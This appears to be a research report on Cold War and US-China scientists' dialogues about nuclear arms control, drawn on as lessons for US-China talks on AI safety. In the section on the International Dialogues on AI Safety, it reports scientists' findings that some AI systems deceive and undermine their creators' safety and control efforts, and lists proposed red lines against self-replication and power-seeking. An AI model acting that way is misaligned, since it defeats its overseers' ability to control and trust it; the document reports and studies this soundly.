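In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel dates the key conversations to 1964, when American scientists made this argument to Soviet colleagues and proposed a treaty. He names two senior Soviet scientists who then helped persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion program, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

The most detailed account of how the argument spread is *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* tests the book's claims one at a time. The evidence is strongest for the claim that the meetings persuaded Soviet scientists. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was apparently deeply skeptical of the American argument. Later that year he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who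 had met him before and after credited informal meetings in between.

These smaller meetings seem to have mattered more than the big conferences. The most important were held by a Soviet-American study group on disarmament, which grew out of an idea raised at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side from 1962 until the group ended in 1975. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that the scientists needed a smaller and more effective format than Pugwash to have any political effect. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who took part, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the group met in the Presidium, the headquarters of the Soviet Academy.

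Participants also got to know each other. At a later Pugwash conference in the Black Sea resort of Sochi, a reporter for Time saw Millionshchikov lunging after a Frisbee thrown by Marshall Shulman, an American specialist on Russia.

At a Pugwash conference in 1967, Soviet delegates disagreed with each other in front of foreigners. One of their leading scientists spoke in favor of limiting ABMs, and a military official spoke against it. Rani reports that Soviet leaders learned of this, and that Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group in December. Official arms talks began in 1969. According to Nazarkin (2021), the two governments agreed in May 1971 to focus on a permanent treaty on missile defense, along with some limits on offensive weapons. They signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, which they reduced to one in 1974, and it lasted until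 the United States withdrew in 2002.

Evangelista believes the scientists made a decisive difference. They had personal and institutional links to the few men who made Soviet arms control policy, including the country's leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet officials also began to use the American argument in public and in private. Kubbig also credits the scientists with a "radical change" in Moscow's position. The political scientist Emanuel Adler, who applied the idea of an epistemic community to nuclear arms control in 1992, describes Pugwash more modestly as a "switchboard" that connected people across the two blocs.

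A Soviet document supports part of this story. After President Reagan proposed a new missile shield in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers* reports that the committee recalled in its letter that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defenses would be futile and worsen the arms race. Soviet testimony of this kind is rare. But the committee was using the story to argue against Reagan's plan, and its letter doesn't cover what Brezhnev did.

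The evidence is weakest for the link between the scientists and the Soviet leaders. Rani found very little sign that scientists appealed to the leaders directly, but Soviet policymaking was so secretive that such appeals could easily have left no trace. Soviet diplomats may have borrowed the American argument only because it made negotiation easier. The leaders could also have heard it from American officials. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967, and Kosygin rejected it.

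Brezhnev had other reasons to sign. He wanted an arms control success, and his advisers may have decided that ABMs would never work well, in which case he was giving up very little. Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. Either the advisers had all lost faith in the technology, and leaders would have agreed without the scientists' warnings, or some optimism remained, and the warnings were crucial. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration also had mixed motives, pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time.

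Rani still calls the treaty a "big win" for Track II diplomacy. One reader of her report objected that this was hard to reconcile with only a 50% chance that Pugwash helped produce it. A historian should not say on those odds that Pugwash caused the treaty, but someone deciding whether to fund a few conferences might be delighted with the same chance of contributing to a major arms control treaty, provided the treaty did some good.

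The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty probably did less than its reputation suggests. Rani points out that the Soviet arsenal kept growing quickly after 1972, and that neither country had been about to build a shield against a full-scale attack. She thinks the treaty was valuable mainly because it improved relations and made later talks easier.

Her findings also show that the meetings gave Soviet scientists repeated chances to question an argument against ABMs that Americans had already worked out among themselves. A Soviet scientist could have read the argument in an American journal, but it would have been framed around American interests. In person, a colleague he trusted could explain why limits were good for the Soviet Union. There is no evidence that the two governments used Pugwash to tell each other about their missile defense plans, and as far as Rani can tell, the trust between scientists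 did not spread to officials.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

By the 1980s American and Soviet scientists had several channels for talking to each other. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which met regularly with a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy and later held similar talks with Chinese scientists. The Federation of American Scientists was in contact with the Soviet committee that had written to it about Reagan's proposed missile defense.

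Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy, founded that committee. The Americans knew him well, and the Soviet leadership already consulted him. Garwin recalls discussing deep cuts in nuclear arsenals with him during the years when Velikhov was involved in Pugwash and Doty's study group. Velikhov had taken part in a Communist Party review that rejected a plan for orbiting missile interceptors as too costly and too vulnerable.

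In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could reliably verify a ban. On May 28, 1986, Velikhov signed an agreement in Moscow with Adrian DeWind of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. According to *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), by Amramina and Pilipenko, the Americans would set up three seismic stations near the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and the agreement also provided for Soviet stations.

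By mid-July the Americans had installed about a dozen instruments in the hills near the site, and Thomas Cochran of the NRDC, one of the American scientists, said the project had strong Soviet support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). In October the NRDC and the Soviet Academy agreed to link six stations by computer with laboratories in both countries and offices in Moscow and Washington. The NRDC expected this to be the first computer network to join multiple American and Soviet facilities.

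Allowing foreign seismologists next to the Soviet test site was a costly signal of the kind that theorists of trust recommend, because a government that planned to cheat on a test ban would not want them there. The scientists could send this signal only because the Soviet leadership let them. They also gave Gorbachev a monitoring arrangement that would have been awkward to make officially, since the Reagan administration did not want the ban that the stations were meant to verify.

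Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that non-governmental organizations can achieve what politicians cannot. That is true of installing the NRDC's instruments, which took about six weeks, but less true of what followed. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's explosions in an official joint experiment, and in 1990 they brought into force a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The NRDC project had shown that Soviet leaders would accept foreign instruments on their territory, which must have made the official experiment easier to imagine. But Gorbachev was by then accepting intrusive inspection in other areas too, so it is hard to say how much the project added.

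### Money, suspicion and state control

Pugwash's reliance on Eaton's money nearly ruined it in the United States. He paid for the first two conferences. When American participants needed travel money for the third, about a dozen donors gave only $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton. He also liked publicity. In 1958 he told a television interviewer that surveillance in the United States was more extensive than the Gestapo's had been. In May 1960, just after wrecking a summit in Paris, Khrushchev delayed his flight and chatted with Eaton and his wife for twenty minutes in front of the press. Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize that summer.

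Newspapers treated the scientists' conferences as Eaton's, and Eaton did little to correct them. The Ford Foundation refused to fund the series. In the fall of 1960 the three American members of the Continuing Committee published a letter saying that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided what they discussed, and that he could attend future ones only as a guest. Suspicion of the conferences continued after the letter, and in 1961 a Senate subcommittee published a study claiming that communists had exploited them.

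Evangelista's evidence is mostly about how ideas reached the Kremlin. The historian Paul Rubinson's work on the American side is a useful corrective, because it suggests that the same people had a much harder time being heard in Washington. As Kraft and Sachse summarize it, American members faced a watchful government and strong anti-communism well after the McCarthy era, and wary funders gave their money to less controversial causes.

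The scientists' access to governments improved when insiders started to attend. Kraft and Sachse see the 1960 Moscow conference as a turning point, after which Western governments began to regard Pugwash as useful and send advisers. Participants came to include Henry Kissinger, Walt Rostow and Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser. Their presence made some meetings closer to Track 1.5 than Track II. It also left Pugwash dependent on who was in the White House, and Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance.

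The Soviet government chose its participants for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Beijing treated Chinese participants in much the same way. In the early years Moscow hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, and Evangelista found that one Soviet participant was a KGB agent. Kraft and Sachse report that delegates on both sides took national positions throughout, especially during crises, even though they spoke of science as a common language.

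The state control that constrained Soviet scientists also gave them better access to those in power than most of their Western colleagues had. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". An American at Pugwash could be fairly confident that what he told a Soviet colleague would reach someone in Moscow, even though he could not be sure that the colleague was speaking sincerely.

### Why the dispute is hard to settle

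Kraft and Sachse argue that Pugwash's influence is very hard to prove, because participants avoided putting sensitive matters on paper and governments still keep many nuclear records secret. They do not argue that Pugwash was unimportant. Confidentiality made people willing to talk, but it also meant that an idea might pass from a conference to an adviser, and from him to a minister, without anyone writing down where it came from.

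How long Pugwash has lasted is one suggested sign of its importance, but it seems a weak one. Organizations can survive because their members enjoy them or because a donor is loyal, and Pugwash had members who plainly valued the company. Its founders' memories are not much better evidence. In Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash*, Rotblat said that the effects of educating Soviet and American scientists were sometimes visible, as with anti-ballistic missiles, and sometimes long delayed. He may have been right, but almost any later change in policy could count as a delayed effect.

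Studying Pugwash also introduces selection bias. People study it because it is famous, and it is famous partly because good things happened while it was meeting. Rani accepts this and says her case shows the most a dialogue might achieve, not what a typical one achieves. Nobody has made a comparable study of the scientific dialogues that achieved nothing.

### Conditions that helped

Each time one of the scientists' ideas made progress, political leaders were already partly interested. Khrushchev wanted a test ban, Brezhnev wanted an arms control agreement, and Gorbachev had stopped testing before the Americans arrived with their seismometers. Rani calls this a window of opportunity, and Kubbig stresses that the scientists raised an important subject at the right moment. Neither the black boxes nor the ABM argument is an example of scientists persuading a government that was firmly opposed.

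The scientists also knew each other before official talks began in 1969. The same people kept meeting in small groups during the eight years between the conversations of 1964 and the ABM Treaty. If they had started only in 1969, they would have had to get acquainted while the negotiators were already at work. Kubbig regards these lasting networks as a second condition of success and the search for common interests as a third.

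Pugwash was also valuable because Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss security with each other in 1957, so even a few days together could teach them a lot. American and Chinese AI researchers already work together, so a new forum would add less just by putting them in touch.

The most important condition was that many participants already had influence with their governments. Artsimovich, Millionshchikov and Velikhov held senior scientific posts in a state that relied on its Academy for advice. On the American side, Wiesner and others moved between universities and the White House. Rotblat and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who did much of the work of running Pugwash, were political outsiders in Britain and the United States and often relied on better-connected colleagues to take ideas to officials. Rani suspects that a dialogue whose members lack such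 connections would have far less influence on policy, which is a serious concern for a forum of academic AI researchers.

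## What happened when American and Chinese scientists discussed nuclear weapons?

American and Chinese scientists have discussed nuclear weapons, with interruptions, since 1988. The talks helped China train arms control specialists, and an exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories helped China guard its nuclear material better. It is much less clear that any of this changed either government's nuclear policy, and participants made most of the claims that it did.

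### China's distance from Pugwash

Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist with a doctorate from Caltech, attended four Pugwash conferences between 1957 and 1960 with Beijing's approval. The historian Gordon Barrett writes in *Minding the Gap* that official Chinese attitudes to Pugwash ranged from ambivalence to hostility over the next 25 years. He finds that the personal networks lasted anyway, and studies them through Zhou and Dorothy Hodgkin, a British chemist and Nobel laureate who became president of Pugwash in the 1970s. When Jerome Wiesner visited China in 1974, he could look up Zhou, whom he had met at the early conferences.

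The friendships kept contact possible, but China stayed out of the main nuclear arms control treaties throughout those years. Barrett's *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* portrays Zhou and other leading scientists mainly as emissaries of the state, according to a review of the book.

### Talks between the academies

On May 23, 1988, Wolfgang Panofsky met in Beijing with about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts, many of whom had worked on nuclear weapons. Panofsky, a physicist, chaired the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control. The only other American present was an undergraduate he had recruited to take notes. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) reconstructs the meeting from Panofsky's diary and Chinese participants' recollections.

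Panofsky got a hearing partly because he was helping China build a particle collider. But Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's bomb project, would decide whether to hold regular talks, and he stayed away from the meeting. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate who had gone to the United States with Zhu as a student in 1946, arranged a lunch for the two men, and Zhu promised to do his best.

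Formal talks began that October, after Zhu obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces. Hu Side, a weapons scientist who took part, described in 2012 how the Chinese participants reported to Zhu every evening and how he suggested what to ask and which opinions to express. As at Pugwash, state control gave the Americans a way to reach an important official but made it hard to know whose views they were hearing.

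China's official position was that it would join arms control talks only after the superpowers made deep cuts in their nuclear weapons and stopped testing, producing and deploying them. In private conversations, Chinese participants told the Americans that this position had softened considerably.

The talks apparently lapsed after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 and resumed in California in 1991. That year Zhu became chairman of the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, a permanent counterpart to Panofsky's committee. All the Chinese group's members worked for the state, while the American committee was privately funded but kept the State Department informed. In *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), the retired Chinese general Yao Yunzhu reports that the two groups were still in dialogue more than thirty years after their talks began.

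Their best-known product is the National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), which defines about 1,000 terms. American and Chinese experts had understood some terms differently. In another dialogue, Chinese participants objected to the word "deterrence" because it suggested blackmail to them, so an American who spoke of strengthening deterrence could alarm them unintentionally. According to the National Academies, the glossary led to an official one, which the five recognized nuclear powers presented in 2015. The two groups have since begun a similar glossary for cybersecurity.

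The talks' effect on treaties is harder to show. Panofsky thought they had probably helped persuade China to give up its claim to "peaceful nuclear explosions" (explosions for purposes such as engineering) and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Richard Garwin, the committee's longest-serving member, counted China's signature of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests among the talks' achievements. But the physicist He Zuoxiu, a Chinese participant who had argued with Panofsky in favor of peaceful explosions, said that he changed his mind because of the pollution they would cause, and that Panofsky had not persuaded him.

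China's behavior before the test ban also suggests that better information does not necessarily lead to restraint. In 1992, when Zhu and his colleagues saw that a ban was coming, they persuaded their government to speed up testing so that it could perfect new warheads in time. China announced a moratorium in July 1996, hours after its last test. Knowing more about arms control helped these scientists advise their government both on signing a treaty and on what to finish before signing.

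The talks' clearest legacy is a group of Chinese arms control specialists. Zhu enlarged the staff working on arms control in 1990, apparently to prepare for the California meeting, and made arms control physics a field in which Chinese students could train. American foundations also spent modest sums in the 1990s training specialists from the Chinese weapons laboratories, who have since risen through the bureaucracy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today*. Hu Side rose higher still, and by 1994 he was running the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons.

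### The exchange between weapons laboratories

Los Alamos, where the United States built its first atomic bombs, had been in touch with Chinese weapons scientists since about 1980. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, repeatedly invited its staff to China, and some of them toured the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. What American visitors learned about the depth and geology of the tunnels there later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs, according to *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by the American diplomats' association AFSA. The Chinese hosts knew that three of the five Americans who visited in 1990 were connected with intelligence analysis.

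*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account of what came next. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first went to China in March 1994, worried that its nuclear material might be as poorly protected as Russia's was after the Soviet collapse. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, a civilian institute that had done no weapons research since 1970, he found safety and security practices that were "lax or non-existent".

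Hecker proposed a program of cooperation to the US Department of Energy, and the State Department approved one in July. Before Hecker's next trip, Yang told him there must be "no mixing" of scientific and official roles. If he came as a scientist, he could deal directly with Hu Side's academy, but if he came as an official, he would have to go through the military commission in Beijing.

That October, Hecker and four colleagues spent several days at the academy's main site in Sichuan. Their hosts struck him as candid and were even willing to discuss Tiananmen Square. They said China wanted a few more nuclear tests before a ban. Hecker later learned that the academy had carried out one of those tests during the week of his visit.

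Hecker wanted to start with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, and work up to the safety of the weapons themselves. Officials in Washington were more cautious. They limited the program to nonproliferation and safeguards (measures to track nuclear material and prevent anyone from diverting it) and had six agencies supervise it. In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, Prindle (1998) traces the program to the State Department's request of July 1994. Hecker replies that it grew out of more than a decade of contact between scientists, and complains that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers because of official control.

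Even the reduced program led to practical work. A Chinese steering group began meeting its American counterpart in 1995. Workshops followed in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the laboratories spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. The Americans supplied sensors, computers and software, and the audience was the Chinese officials and industry managers who would have to adopt such a system.

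### How the exchange ended

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. American investigators suspected a leak from the weapons laboratories. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate the transfer of missile technology by satellite companies. That October it broadened the inquiry to include the laboratories.

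The committee finished its classified report in January 1999 and concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him.

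A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, but had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged a separate assessment of the laboratories' foreign contacts, and thought those contacts might be valuable for safety and nonproliferation. Hecker says that Congress and the government ignored this advice, and that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He is defending his own laboratory, though he also calls Lee's security violations egregious.

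The first volume of the committee's report discussed the American laboratories' dealings with Hu's academy. An arms control specialist at the Livermore laboratory published a response, *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999). Participants disagree about who ended the exchange. Yao writes that the American side halted it, while Hecker says that Washington discouraged contact and Beijing then broke it off.

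In 2004 Hu told Hecker that before the cooperation could resume, the general in charge of Chinese weapons research wanted a letter stating that it had been legal and mutually beneficial. The American official responsible for the laboratories could get agreement on "legal", but the Bush administration would not accept "beneficial". The general would not give way because the scandal had hurt his people. Many Chinese believed the accusations, and some of the country's most honored weapons scientists found that even friends and relatives thought they had merely copied American work.

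Safeguards cooperation did resume with China's civilian nuclear institutes. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training center near Beijing. Chinese specialists who had trained in the United States since the 1980s took senior posts in the civilian nuclear industry and introduced American practices there, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). This is the best evidence that any of these exchanges changed what China did. Hecker believes the improvements spread to every Chinese nuclear site, but he also concedes that he does not know how much the weapons complex adopted.

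Hecker also thinks Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people and did research. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines, with a graduate school and large experimental facilities. This fits his argument that China did not build a modern arsenal simply by theft, but it also makes the exchange harder to defend. A skeptic could argue that learning how to run a weapons laboratory is worth more than a stolen design, and Hecker himself suggests this when he says that the "how" could last forever.

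### Why the academies' talks survived the scandal

The weapons scientists at Hu's academy stopped dealing with the American weapons laboratories after the Cox Report scandal but went on meeting Panofsky's old committee. They also stayed in touch with John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist who had written a history of the Chinese bomb.

The channels differed in how close they came to weapons work. Members of the academies exchanged arguments and definitions, which were hard to portray as stolen secrets. The laboratories sent equipment to China and let scientists with access to secrets visit each other's sites. This closer contact allowed them to improve the protection of nuclear material, which discussion alone could not have done, but it also meant that an accusation of spying was enough to end the laboratory exchanges.

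By 2005 the American laboratories were again demonstrating safeguards at a Chinese civilian institute, and only the exchange with Chinese weapons scientists failed to recover. Belonging to the US government, as the academies' committee and Lewis did not, therefore does not seem to explain why the laboratories suffered. Academics who meet to discuss AI would be in a position much like that of Panofsky's committee. Engineers from frontier labs would have more to teach each other, and their meetings would be easier to shut down.

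Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and continued in the safer format, holding workshops in China on nuclear terrorism and North Korea. His Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem for China, and changed their minds only after several visits and workshops. He also briefed every administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on his visits to North Korean nuclear sites, but writes that his assessments had little impact on American policy.

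### The Beijing and Hawaii dialogues

From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts also met 22 times to discuss nuclear strategy, half the time in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Serving military officers took part in these Track 1.5 meetings. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, organized the American side for most of that time, and its main partners were Chinese think tanks with ties to the military and the foreign ministry. A Pentagon agency paid about $5 million over the 15 years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting.

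*On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how the conversation developed. Santoro and Gromoll both attended many of the meetings, and Santoro helped organize them. At first the Chinese participants read out prepared statements. They met the same people for three to five years before they would say that a subject was under debate in Beijing, and by the late 2000s they were disagreeing with each other in front of the Americans. Small groups and role-playing exercises helped. Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away at first, began sitting along the back wall in about 2009, and later gave papers. Hu Side also appears in this dialogue, on the participant list that Pacific Forum (2013) published for a Beijing meeting.

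Missile defense was one of the main Chinese worries. In 1988 Panofsky told his Chinese audience that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was especially good for China, since China's small arsenal could deter an attack only if some of its missiles would get through. After the United States left the treaty, Chinese participants in the later dialogue kept asking it to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country would remain open to nuclear retaliation by the other. Senior Americans readily agreed that this was already a fact, but said no president could say so to Congress or to allies such as Japan.

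The Chinese participants also assured the Americans that Beijing would not seek as many nuclear weapons as the United States. China's arsenal has since grown from a few hundred warheads to perhaps 600, and the US government expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 5,200, so the assurance may still prove true. But American officials who heard it would have been wrong to conclude that China's arsenal would stay small, and the participants who gave it had no power to make Beijing honor it.

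The American sponsors' main goal was to prepare the way for official talks, but they failed. Chinese officials feared that official talks would bring pressure to reveal more about their forces, and eventually argued that such talks were unnecessary because the unofficial dialogue was working so well. Several Chinese participants favored official talks, but even specialists with close ties to the state could not always get their ideas adopted. One of these participants said that Beijing "was not listening to us".

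The Americans lost patience after the Chinese hosts failed to hold the Beijing meetings planned for 2018 and 2019 and sent less senior people to Hawaii. The Pentagon agency withdrew its funding, and the series formally ended in March 2020. Santoro and Gromoll call the results mixed, but they credit the dialogue with much better mutual understanding and lasting relationships among strategists in the two countries. Yao calls it "successful and fruitful". Santoro concludes in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022) that unofficial talks should be neither a sideshow to official ones nor a substitute for them. Organizers may find that hard to arrange, because a more useful unofficial dialogue gives a reluctant government a better excuse to avoid official talks.

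### Contacts since 2019

Other unofficial meetings have partly filled the gap. Pugwash's *The Sino-US Nuclear Strategic Relationship and International Security* (2019) records that five Americans and 20 Chinese met in Shanghai in December 2019 to discuss arms control. The Pacific Forum series resumed there in March 2024, this time as a Track II dialogue. The Express Tribune reported that it was the only unofficial meeting since the pandemic to discuss nuclear weapons in detail. Liu Chong, a Chinese scholar who has written about the session, thought that some of the agreement the two sides had reached before the pandemic was weakening. In Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, he says that they now disagreed more even about the facts. Participants had spent 15 years building an understanding, and it had apparently begun to fade after about four years without regular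 meetings.

In July 2026, American and Chinese experts met at the nuclear security center outside Beijing that their governments opened together in 2016. NTI (2026), the American nonprofit that helped organize the meeting, says that rivalry between the two governments has derailed their official work on nuclear security, and that NTI is trying to keep the experts talking.

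## What have US-China dialogues on AI produced so far?

American and Chinese experts have been meeting to discuss AI since 2019. Their meetings have produced joint statements, a glossary of military terms and a small circle of people who know each other well, but not yet a forum of the proposed kind. The two longest-running series each have about half of what such a forum would need. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists, but they come from many countries and meet mainly to agree on a public statement. The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University involves only Americans and Chinese, but most of them are security specialists.

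### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, helped organize the meeting and published a statement with 19 signatures. Six of the signatories worked at American institutions, four at Chinese ones, and the rest in Canada or Europe.

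The series moved to Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024, Shanghai in July 2025 and London in April 2026. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk set up, organizes it. Heide, Guest and Aird co-wrote the 2023 blueprint for safety dialogues, so IDAIS is the closest thing to a trial of that blueprint. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. Its partners have included the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, in Venice; the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in Shanghai; and an AI governance group at Oxford for the London meeting.

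Each meeting lasts a few days. Participants discuss technical and political questions, draft a statement, and often present it to more powerful people. In Beijing and Shanghai they met senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice they met policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. None of the meetings has taken place in the United States.

All four founders signed the first three statements and attended the London meeting, but the other participants vary considerably. About two dozen people signed in Beijing. More than half worked in China, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Only a handful worked at American institutions. In Venice the signatories included Zhipu's chief scientist and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. IDAIS is therefore less purely academic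 than its reputation suggests, and a forum restricted to academics would exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models.

### How the statements changed

In the first statement, the signatories warned that AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability and require independent audits, and they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also called for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed certain red lines, but they did not say where those lines should be.

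In Beijing, participants proposed prohibiting AI systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Silicon UK reported that they also recalled that scientists and governments had helped avert a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War.

The Venice statement addressed what to do when a developer crossed one of the red lines already set. It proposed international agreements and institutions for emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research into how to verify safety claims by developers and states. Read alone, the statement is vague about the risks, as Futurism complained, but the scientists had listed the dangers in Beijing six months earlier.

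The Shanghai meeting was about deception by AI systems. By then the scientists had experimental evidence to discuss, and they wrote that some existing systems showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for mandatory testing before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and systems that are safe by design.

Sixteen months after the Beijing meeting, the scientists reported that AI systems were doing something very close to what they had wanted to prohibit. In London they added that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, which comes close to another of the prohibitions they had proposed in Beijing. No shutdown followed, because the scientists' statements are not binding. They are better understood as a record of what some senior researchers in both countries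 were willing to sign at the time.

The London meeting, held at the Royal Society, was about misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. The full statement appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society"). It first covers cyberattacks, including a one-year forecast by the signatories, and then biological weapons. Loss of control over AI, a central worry in Shanghai, appears mainly in a sentence near the end about future dangers.

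The London recommendations are also much more specific than the earlier ones. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, and to write those levels into a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary promises. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to a new model so they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. For closed models, the signatories recommended identity checks and monitoring of users. Neither works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so for those models the scientists recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

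These proposals would place some burden on companies in both countries. The leading American labs keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI publish open-weight ones. The scientists agreed on demands for both kinds of model, which is a modest achievement because each delegation might have preferred to regulate the other's industry.

The change of subject also makes sense diplomatically, because the governments could act on much of the London statement out of mutual interest alone. But officials were already worried about terrorists and hackers. If the scientists concentrate on dangers that governments find easy to discuss, they may neglect loss of control, where officials are more likely to learn something new from them.

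The English statement and its official Chinese translation do not quite match. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, and the Chinese version puts the stakes at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English version defines a non-state actor as an individual, criminal group or other non-governmental entity with the intent and ability to misuse AI, while the Chinese version defines it as anyone acting without a government's authorization. A criminal gang that hacked on a government's orders would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. This may just be careless translation, but Washington and Beijing have accused each other of sponsoring hackers for years, and the difference could mislead a negotiator who relied on the statement.

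### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019, when the Americans approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, about regular talks on AI and national security. Several members described what followed in Brookings' public webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said he and his colleagues had feared an arms race in which neither country understood what the other was trying to do. They chose a bilateral format because they thought norms about nuclear weapons had first emerged between two countries and then spread.

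Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, has led the American delegation in recent years. Its members have included Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has taken part from the beginning, and later members include Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist. Xiao said that 20 to 30 Chinese experts contribute, though not all attend every meeting. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, fund the dialogue.

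The group had met 11 times by January 2025, in third countries or by video during the pandemic, and planned a twelfth round in Munich the following month. A 2026 essay in China Focus still gave the total as 12. Unless that figure is out of date, the dialogue has slowed from about two rounds a year.

Meserole attributed the trust within the group partly to privacy, since members published nothing about their discussions for the first few years, and partly to dinners and side conversations. The friendships formed at the first meetings were especially useful when the pandemic forced everyone online.

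He thought that some of the most valuable work was in the memos each delegation wrote before the early rounds, setting out how it understood AI, including how AI systems fail. Each side had reason to worry that the other did not understand these failures and would rush out unsafe military systems, which would have been an argument for rushing too. The memos weakened that argument. They were also better evidence than a declaration of good intentions, because it is hard to explain competently how a system fails without understanding it. However, people who understand a danger may still not act on it, and a think tank's memo does not show what the army knows.

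Schneider designed many of the exercises. The first were simple hypothetical cases that got people to stop reciting their usual positions. Later ones dealt with disinformation, the accidental use of AI-enabled weapons, and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons. She made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. When the delegations met in person, she sometimes put Americans and Chinese on the same team and asked them to stop a mistake from turning into a war.

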